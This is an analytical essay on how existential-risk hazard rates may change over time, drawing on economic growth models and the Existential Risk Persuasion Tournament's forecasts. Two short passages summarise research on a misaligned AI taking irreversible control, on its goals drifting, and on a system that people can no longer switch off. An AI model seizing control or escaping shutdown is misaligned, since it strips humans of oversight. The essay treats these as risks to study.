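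A rate of one in 100 billion a year is about 100,000 times lower than Ord's guess for natural risk alone. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) considers a one in 100 million chance of surviving a billion years. Even that small chance requires a constant risk of no more than about two in a million per century.

No track record could show that a rate was this low. By the method used for natural risk, establishing a 10-to-1 bound of one in 100 billion a year would take about 230 billion years of survival, many times the age of the universe. A claim that humanity has reached a safe constant rate therefore has to rest on an understanding of what could still go wrong, and that understanding has to be complete.

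### A world reset to 1924

Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a severe shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, because nobody would have nuclear weapons or modern biotechnology. Anyone who judged safety by the hazard rate at the time would have to call the shock an improvement.

The first atomic bomb came only 21 years after 1924. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people in a world reset to 1924 technology would largely have to relive the past century's nuclear standoffs, polluting industrialisation and biotechnological dangers. In their basic model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, so people would face the cumulative hazard from 1924 to today a second time. Later hazards would be delayed but otherwise unchanged.

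Ord puts the existential risk in the twentieth century at 1 percent. If each replay of that century carried the same risk, one replay would reduce humanity's chance of survival by 1 percent, and 69 replays would reduce it by about half. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that with enough replays a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

Halting technology permanently at its 1924 level would avoid the later dangers, but in this model it would give no chance of surviving for ever, because every level of technology has a hazard rate above zero. Over a finite future, a permanent halt could still be safer if the 1924 rate was low enough and the later dangers were great enough.

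The example also assumes that people would act the same way the second time. Survivors who remembered the first time might handle nuclear weapons more carefully, or they might build them sooner because they already knew it was possible. Either would change the area under the replay's hazard curve, and we could not work out by how much from the lower rate at its start.

### What the present rate is good for

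An estimate of the present rate can still be useful, because many questions don't concern the whole future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the probability of avoiding extinction for a finite period from the probability of avoiding it forever, and notes that neither is informative without its time span and assumptions.

The present rate is enough to estimate cumulative hazard when the horizon is short compared with the time over which the rate changes. If the rate starts at h₀ and grows continuously at g a year, the cumulative hazard after t years is h₀(e^(gt) − 1)/g, whereas assuming a constant rate gives h₀t. For small gt, the true cumulative hazard is higher than the constant-rate estimate by a factor of about 1 + gt/2. On curve A, the estimate is about 9 percent too low after six years and 14 percent too low after ten. These errors hardly matter when the rate is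 uncertain by a factor of ten or more. After 150 years, the estimate is too low by a factor of twenty.

Curve A is safer for someone who cares only about the next eighty years, with a total risk of 3.3 percent against 5.9 percent on curve B. Someone concerned with the next two centuries would rank the curves differently, and each ranking is correct for the period it covers.

Governments can often base decisions on near-term risk, without forecasting risk centuries ahead. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the interests of people alive today already justify much more spending on prevention. They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, a broader category than existential catastrophe, and use Ord's estimates to put the risk from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war at 17 percent or more over a century. Assuming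 a constant risk per decade, they get about 1.85 percent for the next ten years. The economist Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, also works with risk over the next decade. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

Both need the rate for the coming decade, which an average over the century may misstate. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI and pandemics may be more than ten years away, though they expect better preparation in later decades to offset this at least partly. If the hazard rate instead rose in a straight line from zero, the same 17 percent risk over the century would mean a risk of only about 0.19 percent in the first decade, a tenth of their figure.

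Another reason Thorstad would object to the emphasis on total risk is that he doubts people alive now can do much to lower the risk a million centuries from now. They can do something about the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, so he prefers to discuss risk per period. That is a good reason to study near-term rates when choosing what to do, but it doesn't make a low near-term rate evidence of security, because humanity could be in great danger from something that nobody alive today can prevent.

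The near-term rate sets a minimum for the total risk. If the risk over the next decade is 2 percent, the risk over the whole future is at least 2 percent, however safe later generations become. A high rate today can therefore rule out a very low total, but the total may still be high even if today's rate is low.

Asteroids are a rare case in which researchers can say how far ahead they are confident. *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* (Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues, 2023) reports that the catalogue of kilometre-sized asteroids and comets near the Earth is almost complete, and that no object in it threatens to hit us in the next 100 years. Beyond that, small errors in the measured orbits grow too large for the usual predictions, so the researchers calculate how close each object's orbit comes to the Earth's over thousands of years, and estimate the chance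 of a very close encounter during the periods when the orbits nearly cross. This lets them rank the objects by how dangerous they might become, but not rule out an impact.

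## What could make the rate rise or fall?

Nobody can predict man-made dangers a century ahead the way astronomers can predict the orbits of asteroids. Anyone who forecasts that the rate of these dangers will rise or fall therefore needs to identify a change in the world that would cause it. The rate could rise if more people gain the means to cause a catastrophe, or if new technologies are more dangerous than old ones. It could fall if humanity moves quickly through its most dangerous stage of development, or grows rich enough to pay for safety.

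### More people with the means

The simplest mechanism for a rising rate comes from Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. Let E be the number of actors (people, groups or governments) able to end civilisation, and P the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently and the first attempt always succeeds, the chance of surviving y years is

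S(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

If E actors each have a small, fixed chance P per year of causing an existential catastrophe, the hazard rate is constant at E × P and the median lifetime is about 0.7/(E × P) years. For example, ten thousand actors, each with a one in ten million chance per year, produce a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year and a median lifetime of about 700 years.

If the number of actors grows by a fraction r each year, the rate grows at the same pace. A median that would be M years under a constant rate then shrinks to ln(1 + rM)/r years. The table applies this formula to a median of 600 years.

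| Yearly growth in actors | Median lifetime | Growth in actors by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 years | none |
| 0.5% | 277 years | 4-fold |
| 1% | 195 years | 7-fold |
| 2% | 128 years | 13-fold |
| 5% | 69 years | 31-fold |

The third row needs only a sevenfold increase, which is easy to imagine for a skill that is spreading, although Sotos warns that exponential growth becomes absurd over long periods. He counts about two actors able to end civilisation today, the leaders of the United States and Russia. To gauge how many there could be, he searched a database of medical research and found about 1.5 million people who had published on genetic techniques in eight years, almost 180,000 of them at least five times. Far fewer can engineer an organism now, as he says, and none of them can yet end civilisation.

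P is the weak point because the historical record constrains it only loosely. If two leaders have had this power since 1949, the record contains about 154 actor-years without a catastrophe. The method used earlier for natural risk then gives a 10-to-1 upper bound on P of 1.5 percent a year. Sotos's examples for biotechnology use values between one in ten million and one in a billion, which are too small for any record to support. P could also change as E grows. The first people to acquire a dangerous skill might be carefully vetted professionals and later ones less so, which would make the rate rise faster than E. Better screening could have the opposite effect.

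Sotos also calls his lifetimes a best case for any given average P, because some actors are more dangerous than others. He is right if we know the average, but uncertainty about the average raises the chance of survival, as it does for any unknown rate. His model also counts the end of a civilisation's ability to communicate between the stars. Humanity might recover from such a collapse, in which case the rate of existential catastrophe would be lower than E × P.

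### New technologies

Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a weapon of mass destruction that anyone could build at home. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity becomes much better at preventing dangerous acts by individuals and at coordinating between states. By "devastation" Bostrom means something much milder than existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if extinction remained unlikely.

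If each new technology has the same chance p of being a black ball, the hazard rate is p times the number of new technologies per year. The rate rises if invention speeds up, or if later technologies are more dangerous than earlier ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if technology has long grown at a roughly constant percentage rate, this kind of risk can have risen only if each percent of growth has become more dangerous.

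The absence of black balls so far is weak evidence that p, the chance of drawing one, is low. A thousand harmless draws would give a 10-to-1 bound on p of 0.23 percent, but there is no natural way to count technologies, and later draws may differ from earlier ones. Knowing how hard the most destructive known technologies are to use, and whether they are getting easier to use, would be more informative.

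Advanced AI could make the rate rise even after humanity has survived its introduction. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the most important decisions. If its goals conflict with ours, extinction could come immediately, or later, when the AI learns something new or gains a new capability, or when a random event triggers a risk that has been building up. They expect such a takeover to be irreversible, so people who noticed the rising risk could no longer do anything about it.

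Suppose the annual hazard rate starts at zero and rises by 0.01 percentage points each time output doubles. Growiec and Prettner think full automation could raise economic growth towards 20 or 30 percent a year. With 25 percent growth, the total risk over a century would be 16 percent, compared with 1.4 percent with 2 percent growth. But the slower economy faces more risk before its output has grown a thousandfold. It takes about 350 years to reach that point and accumulates a risk of 16 percent, while the faster one takes 28 years and accumulates 1.4 percent.

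The effect of faster growth depends on what happens to the hazard rate at higher levels of output. If the rate keeps rising, or levels off above zero, catastrophe is eventually certain and faster growth only makes it happen sooner. If the world becomes safe at a higher level of output, reaching that level sooner saves lives.

### Passing through danger faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner base their argument for faster development on that second possibility. They start with a model in which the hazard rate, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. The rate δ(A) may rise or fall from one level to the next, and technology keeps advancing through every level.

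Since each level of technology occurs only once, the cumulative hazard can be added up over technology instead of time:

∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Here dA/dt is the speed at which technology advances. The right-hand side multiplies the hazard rate at each level of technology by the time humanity spends at that level. A stretch of development with a hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard if it takes fifty years and 0.05 if it takes twenty-five.

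If the total area under the curve is finite, speeding up any stretch of development reduces it. Suppose the area is 0.4, which means a 67 percent chance of survival. Doubling the speed of all future development would halve the area and raise that chance to 82 percent. People alive at the time might think things had got worse, because the rate would climb sooner. For the same reason, sending the world back to 1924 would not make it safer in the long run.

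Doubling the speed of technological growth leaves an infinite area under the hazard curve infinite, but a larger change can make it finite. For example, when the hazard rate is proportional to 1/A, where A is the level of technology, growth by a fixed amount each year lowers the rate too slowly for humanity to survive for ever. Growth by a fixed percentage lowers it exponentially, which makes permanent survival possible.

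All of this assumes that everything relevant to risk speeds up together, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a limitation. In their earlier example, where safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, speeding up only dangerous technology can eliminate any chance of permanent survival. Real policies rarely speed everything up together. For example, vaccine research and research that makes pathogens easier to engineer can move at different speeds, and governments can influence both.

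The model also gives no reason to expect δ(A) to fall at high levels of technology. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn to economics.

### Buying safety

In their second model, technology determines how much people could consume, and a planner decides what fraction x of this they actually do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by forgoing profitable but dangerous products. The hazard rate is

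δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make three assumptions about the exponents:

- α is above zero, so technology always raises the rate if x stays the same.
- β is above 1, so each further sacrifice of consumption buys less safety than the last.
- β is greater than α, so a society that keeps its consumption level and spends all the gains from new technology on safety can make the rate fall.

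If α = 1 and β = 2, and technology doubles while consumption stays the same, the fraction x halves. The technology alone would double the rate, and the extra safety spending alone would cut it to a quarter, so together they halve it. If β were no greater than α, only reducing consumption to zero could prevent an eventual catastrophe.

The planner maximises expected welfare, giving less weight to future welfare. At first, people are poor and extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner sets x = 1 and the rate rises with technology. Later, extra consumption matters less and there is a better future to protect, so the planner lowers x. If x falls fast enough, the rate falls too. Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern once proposed for inequality.

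Whether the rate falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use γ = 1.5, a central estimate from macroeconomics, at which doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by about 65 percent. If γ is above 1, the rate eventually falls by a constant percentage each year, and humanity has a chance of surviving forever. If γ is exactly 1, the rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow. If γ is below 1, the rate settles at a constant level above zero.

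Their simulation starts in 1949, with technology growing at 2 percent a year. The simulated hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern, and it starts to fall about 25 years from now. The chance of survival from today onwards is about 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the parameters partly to make the graph clear, so the 65 percent is an illustration rather than a forecast.

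With these parameters, the formulas imply that the rate eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year, halving about every 170 years. Five centuries after the peak, it would still be around 2 percent a century. More than 90 percent of the remaining cumulative hazard lies after the peak, so passing the peak would not justify less caution.

The fraction x falls by at least 1.2 percent a year, so within a century of the turning point, people would give up more than two thirds of what they could consume. They would still get richer, because technology grows faster than x falls, but only by about 0.8 percent a year.

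Present spending is far below this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, though they consider it far too low as a measure of everything that contributes to safety. Their optimal path includes no safety spending before the turning point, so low spending today doesn't refute the model. But they admit that the abrupt switch from no safety spending to a great deal is unappealing, and that a different hazard function would make the increase more gradual.

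*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* concludes that models in which richer societies put more weight on safety relative to growth seem consistent with the data. But much of the safety that rich countries buy, such as better hospitals and cleaner air, is for themselves. Protection against existential catastrophe benefits everyone, including people who have paid nothing towards it and people not yet born, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others.

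Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy, such as spending too little on safety, could weaken or reverse their result. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of the model, one commenter objects that countries may develop dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. That seems to me*—*

though the model cannot settle it—a more serious problem than low spending, because growing richer would do nothing to remove the fear.

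### When development itself is the danger

The danger discussed so far has been a state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model transition risk by making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of development raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly rate by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level of technology, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the total by 29 percent, and if ζ is 2, it doubles the total.

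Safety policy can change this threshold. Once people are already giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk whenever ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 for β = 2 and γ = 1.5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against relying on this result, because it assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can do that, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

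In a December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter commentary, takes this as an argument against slowing down, but growth can still be faster than the safest rate. Suppose a step of technology takes a year at today's speed, state risk is 0.1 percent a year at any speed, and transition risk is 0.025 percent a year at today's speed and grows with the square of the speed. The total risk of the step is then lowest at twice today's speed, and slowing to that speed from a faster one would reduce it.

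| Speed | State risk per step | Transition risk per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 0.200% | 0.013% | 0.213% |
| Today's | 0.100% | 0.025% | 0.125% |
| Twice today's | 0.050% | 0.050% | 0.100% |
| Four times today's | 0.025% | 0.100% | 0.125% |

The safest growth rate here is twice today's. If the two starting risks were swapped, it would be half of today's. The safest rate is positive in both cases, so a government that knows only that it is positive can't tell whether to speed up or slow down.

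Delay can also reduce total risk if developers use the extra time for safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models an AI developer whose transition risk depends on how far its systems advance, not how fast, so slowing down by itself only adds state risk. In one scenario, doing safety research first and then following the normal path of development leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The scenario uses a forecasting group's judgements, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. If the reduction is very small, most of the benefit disappears.

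### Is this a time of perils?

The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations discover how to destroy themselves, and that some learn to limit their use of this power while others perish. Thorstad calls the corresponding view about humanity the time of perils hypothesis. On this view, existential risk will stay high for several centuries, then drop to a low level if humanity survives.

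Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. In the later version, *High risk, low reward*, he makes the weaker claim that it is not well supported. He stresses that the hypothesis can justify hopes for a very long future only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. At 20 percent risk per century, humanity has a 64 percent chance of getting through two centuries but only an 11 percent chance of getting through ten. Even a later drop to 2 percent per century would not be enough.

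According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad thinks the Kuznets curve is the best argument for the hypothesis. But he objects that the model he examined, an earlier one by Aschenbrenner, treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from advances in technology. If so, richer people might consume less for the sake of safety without becoming much safer.

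Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model avoids this criticism, since technology now raises the rate directly. This is only a partial answer, because the model still depends on the assumption that giving up consumption reduces the risk from technology faster than technology increases it (β > α). Someone who doubts that money can buy safety from engineered pandemics or advanced AI will doubt this assumption too. It would help to know whether the cost of protecting against a given danger, such as a new virus, falls faster than the cost of creating it. Even if the assumption holds, the simulated rate is still about 2 percent a century five hundred years after the peak, a much slower decline than Thorstad asks for.

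Another defence of the hypothesis is that there may be only a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover. If ten remain and each has a 1 percent chance of ending in catastrophe when it arrives, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving them all. With a thousand, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. Sotos gives a reason to expect many. Influenza A has about 880 million variants that differ in two places in its genome, and although only a tiny share would behave differently, a defence against one attack may not work against the next. A limited number also helps only if the danger ends once a technology has arrived, but nuclear weapons have remained a state risk for eighty years. Evidence that new kinds of catastrophic danger were becoming rarer while research continued to grow, and that societies were eliminating some of the old ones, would support this defence.

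Settling other planets would protect against disasters that strike one world at a time. If three self-sufficient settlements each had an independent 10 percent chance of destruction per century, the chance of losing all three in the same century would be 0.1 percent. A further 1 percent chance that a shared danger, such as a hostile AI, destroyed all three would raise the total to 1.1 percent. Almost all of that would come from the shared danger, so more settlements would hardly reduce it. Timing is also a problem, because Sotos expects civilisations to develop advanced biotechnology well before they spread to other planets. To estimate the benefit, we would need to know how soon a settlement could survive without supplies from Earth and how much of today's risk would follow people there.

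Better institutions could lower the rate sooner by controlling dangerous materials or preventing war between great powers. Thorstad grants that institutions founded now might reduce risk for several centuries, but he doubts that they or their successors would last for millions of years. They might not need to last that long if each generation could replace them, though each replacement could fail. Sotos does not know whether anything short of perfect surveillance could reduce P to zero. A government capable of such surveillance could become a permanent tyranny, which many authors count as an existential catastrophe. How often states have broken arms control treaties or hidden weapons programmes is some evidence of how long such controls last.

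Advanced AI might suppress other risks more thoroughly. Growiec and Prettner think one system could come to dominate the rest, and in their best case its goals match human flourishing. Such a system could end the rivalry between states and watch for engineered diseases. The hazard rate would then spike when the AI took control and be very low afterwards. But they also argue that humanity would have to get the system's goals right on the first critical attempt, and that those goals might change as it developed. If they did change, the rate after the spike might not be low. Tests of whether AI systems keep the same goals as they become more capable would provide some evidence about this, although a test on a system that people can still switch off is imperfect evidence about one that they can't.

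Defenders of the time of perils hypothesis can also reply that no rival is better supported. Nobody has good evidence that risk will stay at 20 percent per century for the next five thousand years, either. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a constant rate as the default, and it is stronger against Thorstad's 2022 claim that the hypothesis is probably false than against his later claim. But it does not make the hypothesis likely, because the hypothesis requires risk to be high now, fall soon and end up very low, while the alternatives include every risk curve that fails at least one of these conditions.

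Even a modest credence in the time of perils hypothesis makes a large difference to the long-run forecast. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that risk will stay at 20 percent per century for two centuries and then fall to almost nothing, and otherwise expects 20 percent per century to continue. Humanity's chance of surviving fifty centuries is then 6.4 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that risk falls. With a credence of 1 percent, the chance would be about 0.64 percent. The risk over the next two centuries is the same under both hypotheses, so surviving that long would not help to decide between them.

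## What do forecasts say about future rates?

None of these mechanisms settles whether the hazard rate will rise or fall, so researchers have also asked people for forecasts. A forecast for one date gives only an average rate up to that date. Forecasts for several dates give a rough hazard curve, with an average rate for each interval.

### From dated forecasts to rates

Suppose someone states the probability of extinction by two dates, t₁ and t₂. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives S(t₁) and S(t₂). Since H(t) = −ln S(t), the average rate between the two dates is

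[ln S(t₁) − ln S(t₂)] / (t₂ − t₁)

If a forecaster at the end of 2026 puts the risk at 2 percent by the end of 2050 and 5 percent by the end of 2100, the average rate is 0.084 percent a year up to the end of 2050 and 0.062 percent a year from 2051 to 2100. The total risk more than doubles between the two dates, but the forecaster expects the rate to fall.

Many published estimates give the probability of a catastrophe by only one date. Aird (2020) collected such estimates in a database and converted them to yearly rates. The median rate for total risk is 0.19 percent. The philosopher John Leslie's estimate of a 30 percent risk over five centuries becomes 0.07 percent a year, and the astronomer Martin Rees's even odds that present civilisation would survive the century become 0.71 percent. Aird warns that these estimates are unlikely to be very independent, because many of the estimators had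 probably seen each other's figures.

A more recent survey of nuclear experts also covers only one date. The experts gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045.

### The Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 participants for forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biosecurity.

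Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them with a team from their own group, then with a mixed team, and finally saw other teams' arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. It could not wait until 2100 to judge forecasts for later dates, so for those it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards participants for predicting other forecasters' answers.

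*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 1 percent chance of extinction by 2100 and the median domain expert gave 6 percent. Counting from the end of 2022, these forecasts imply average rates of 0.013 and 0.079 percent a year. Both are below Ord's 0.18 percent, but the tournament counted only extinction, defined as a population below 5,000.

Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, gives the superforecasters' medians for all three dates. The rates below follow from the formula.

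| Cause of extinction | Medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Yearly rate to 2030 | Yearly rate 2030–2050 | Yearly rate 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 0.01%, 0.3%, 1% | 0.0013% | 0.0145% | 0.0141% |
| AI | 0.0001%, 0.03%, 0.38% | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.074% | 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0013% |
| Natural dangers except disease | 0.0004%, 0.0014%, 0.0043% | 0.00005% | 0.00005% | 0.00006% |

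The total rate rises about twelvefold after 2030 and then stays level. Using only the figure for 2100 would therefore overestimate the rate before 2030 by a factor of ten. The natural rate barely changes, at about one in two million a year, as expected for dangers such as asteroids. This is some evidence that the forecasters were not simply giving larger numbers for later dates.

The superforecasters also forecast catastrophes that kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. Their median probabilities were 0.85 percent by 2030, 3.85 percent by 2050 and 9.05 percent by 2100, which imply annual rates of 0.11 percent before 2030, 0.15 percent from 2030 to 2050 and 0.11 percent from 2050 to 2100. The rate of catastrophe therefore hardly changes, while the rate of extinction rises from about 1 percent of the catastrophe rate before 2030 to 13 percent after 2050. Taken at face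 value, the medians imply that catastrophes will stay about as frequent as they are now but become much more likely to kill everyone.

### Why a curve of medians can mislead

These rates come from medians of separate questions, and the median answer for 2050 may come from a different person than the median answer for 2100. The resulting curve need not match anyone's view. Here are three invented forecasters:

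| Forecaster | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 | Yearly rate in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 5% | 0.101% |
| B | 1% | 1.2% | 0.004% |
| C | 2% | 2.1% | 0.002% |
| Curve through the medians | 1% | 2.1% | 0.022% |

The median of the three rates is 0.004 percent a year, but the curve through the medians gives a rate more than five times as high. One can avoid this problem by calculating each person's rates first and then taking the median, or by averaging everyone's survival probabilities at each date, as one would when the rate is uncertain.

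The tournament's medians do not add up across causes either. For extinction by 2100, the superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons, engineered and natural pathogens, and other natural dangers sum to about 0.47 percent, less than half of their median for all causes. The remainder might come from other dangers, such as technologies not yet invented, or it might result from taking medians.

Forecasters also disagree far more than the medians suggest. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo 2024) converts 157 participants' forecasts for 2100 into constant yearly rates. Without the five people who answered exactly zero, the median was 0.029 percent a year and the mean was 0.165 percent. The forecast at the 95th percentile was about 68,000 times the one at the 5th. These two forecasts correspond to a total risk by 2100 of roughly 49 percent and one in 100,000, respectively.

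Grilo's mean is an average of rates. Treating it as a known rate gives a 12 percent risk by 2100. By Jensen's inequality, this must be higher than the average of the same people's answers.

For AI, forecasts for 2030 varied even more than those for 2100, so the early part of the curve is not necessarily more reliable. How a question is asked can matter as much as who answers it. Members of the public gave a median 5 percent chance of extinction by 2100 when researchers asked for a percentage, but the median was about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. Superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, but they can rarely check a forecast of one in a million.

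### Where the two groups disagree

The AI experts' median forecast of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. When the forecasts are expressed as rates, the ratio between the two groups varies a lot from one interval to another.

| Extinction from AI | To 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, yearly rate | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |
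| AI experts, yearly rate | 0.0025% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Ratio | 200 | 36 | 6 |

The experts' rate is highest between 2030 and 2050, while the superforecasters' rate is still rising after 2050. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about when the danger arrives. This conclusion is tentative, because there were only 29 AI experts and the warning about medians applies here too.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance of extinction by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200. The experts gave 6 and 7 percent. The implied rate for the twenty-second century is 0.020 percent a year for the superforecasters and 0.011 percent for the experts, so the experts see more risk than the superforecasters in this century but less in the next. The experts' figures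 are consistent with a transition risk that is mostly over by 2100, although their rate after 2100 depends on a one-point difference between two rounded medians.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument hardly changed either side's views. They say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of being proved wrong. In support of the second explanation, they found that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried others were.

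If they are right, the later parts of a hazard curve reflect forecasters' prior views more than the early parts do. The explanation could apply to the superforecasters too, since they didn't change their minds either.

Hadshar reports that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for all superforecasters. But predicting opinions is a different skill from predicting catastrophes. The superforecasters did better than the experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

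### Choosing when the danger starts

A forecast of the risk by a single date does not show when the risk occurs, but one can derive a changing rate from it by assuming when the danger begins. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) does this for engineered pathogens. Superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.01 percent that these pathogens would cause extinction by 2100, and domain experts gave a median of 1 percent.

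To find a start date, Clancy turned to a milder event for which the tournament asked about all three dates, an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. Converting the medians into rates gave him the following:

| Group | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.04% a year | 0.06% a year | 0.05% a year |
| Domain experts | 0.18% a year | 0.35% a year | 0.05% a year |

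Both groups expect the rate to rise after 2030. Clancy calls this weak evidence, because the changes are small compared with the spread of answers and only 14 of the experts specialised in biosecurity.

He then adjusts for the possibility of radical change, since a forecaster might expect few pandemics in 2090 only because advanced AI will have transformed the world by then. From other tournament questions, he infers that the domain experts see about a 30 percent chance of such a change by 2100, through either explosive economic growth or extinction from other causes, and that the superforecasters see a chance of under 4 percent.

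Finally, he puts the start of the dangerous period at around 2037 or 2038. His model has no such extinction risk before then, and he assumes that the rate is constant afterwards unless civilisation changes fundamentally. He chose the date from a range of combinations consistent with the forecasts, preferring ones that made the period more dangerous but not implausibly short. For the experts, this gives the extinction rate of 0.023 percent a year mentioned earlier.

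The experts' rate follows from a 1 percent risk and a 70 percent chance that the world doesn't change fundamentally. Dividing 1 percent by 0.7 gives a risk of about 1.43 percent if there is no such change. Spread over the 63 years from 2037 to 2100, this is 0.023 percent a year. (Weighting each year by the chance that the change has not yet happened would give about 0.020 percent.) The table applies the same calculation to other dangerous periods, keeping the risk by 2100 at 1.43 percent.

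| Dangerous period | Yearly rate while it lasts | Risk from 2100 to 2200 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2023 onwards | 0.019% | 1.9% |
| From 2037 onwards | 0.023% | 2.3% |
| From 2050 onwards | 0.029% | 2.8% |
| From 2075 onwards | 0.058% | 5.6% |
| From 2090 onwards | 0.144% | 13.4% |
| From 2037 to 2050 only | 0.111% | zero |

Moving the start date anywhere between 2023 and 2050 changes the later rate by at most about half. The two groups' rates differ by much more, a factor of about 140 in Clancy's estimate. But the near-term rate depends entirely on the start date. The rate in 2030 is 0.019 percent with a start in 2023 and zero with any of the other dates.

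The assumption that the period doesn't end matters even more for the long run. The experts' forecasts for pandemics fall sharply after 2050, which suggests that many of them may expect the danger to pass. If it passed completely in 2050, the rate before then would be five times Clancy's figure, and there would be no such risk in the twenty-second century.

### Beyond the last forecast

For longer periods, assumptions about how the hazard rate changes over time can matter more than the forecasts. Suppose that either the superforecasters' 1 percent or the domain experts' 6 percent by 2100 is right, and that the rate is constant until then. The total risk over the 1,000 years from the end of 2022 still depends on what happens to the rate after 2100.

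| Rate after 2100 | 1,000-year risk, superforecasters | 1,000-year risk, domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Drops to zero | 1% | 6% |
| Halves every century | 2.8% | 16% |
| Stays constant | 12% | 55% |
| Doubles every three centuries | 35% | 93% |

The superforecasters' total changes by a factor of 35 depending on which row is used, whereas the groups' forecasts for 2100 differ by a factor of six. We cannot tell which row is right from the tournament's forecasts for 2030, 2050 or 2100.

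Sepulveda-Jimenez, in a single-author study from 2026, makes the same point with more elaborate models. He asks how likely civilisation is to suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, and compares three structures for the hazard:

- a time of perils;
- a Markov chain, in which several dangers compete to end civilisation;
- a causal model, in which the rate depends on how technological capability and governance develop.

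He bases the natural rate on the bound from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues and updates the models on the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100. The median risk of collapse ranges across the models from about 1 to about 49 percent, equivalent to constant rates of 0.1 and 6.7 percent per century. This range is wider than the uncertainty within any one model. He concludes that a single figure for long-run risk is best read as a statement about the modeller's assumptions.

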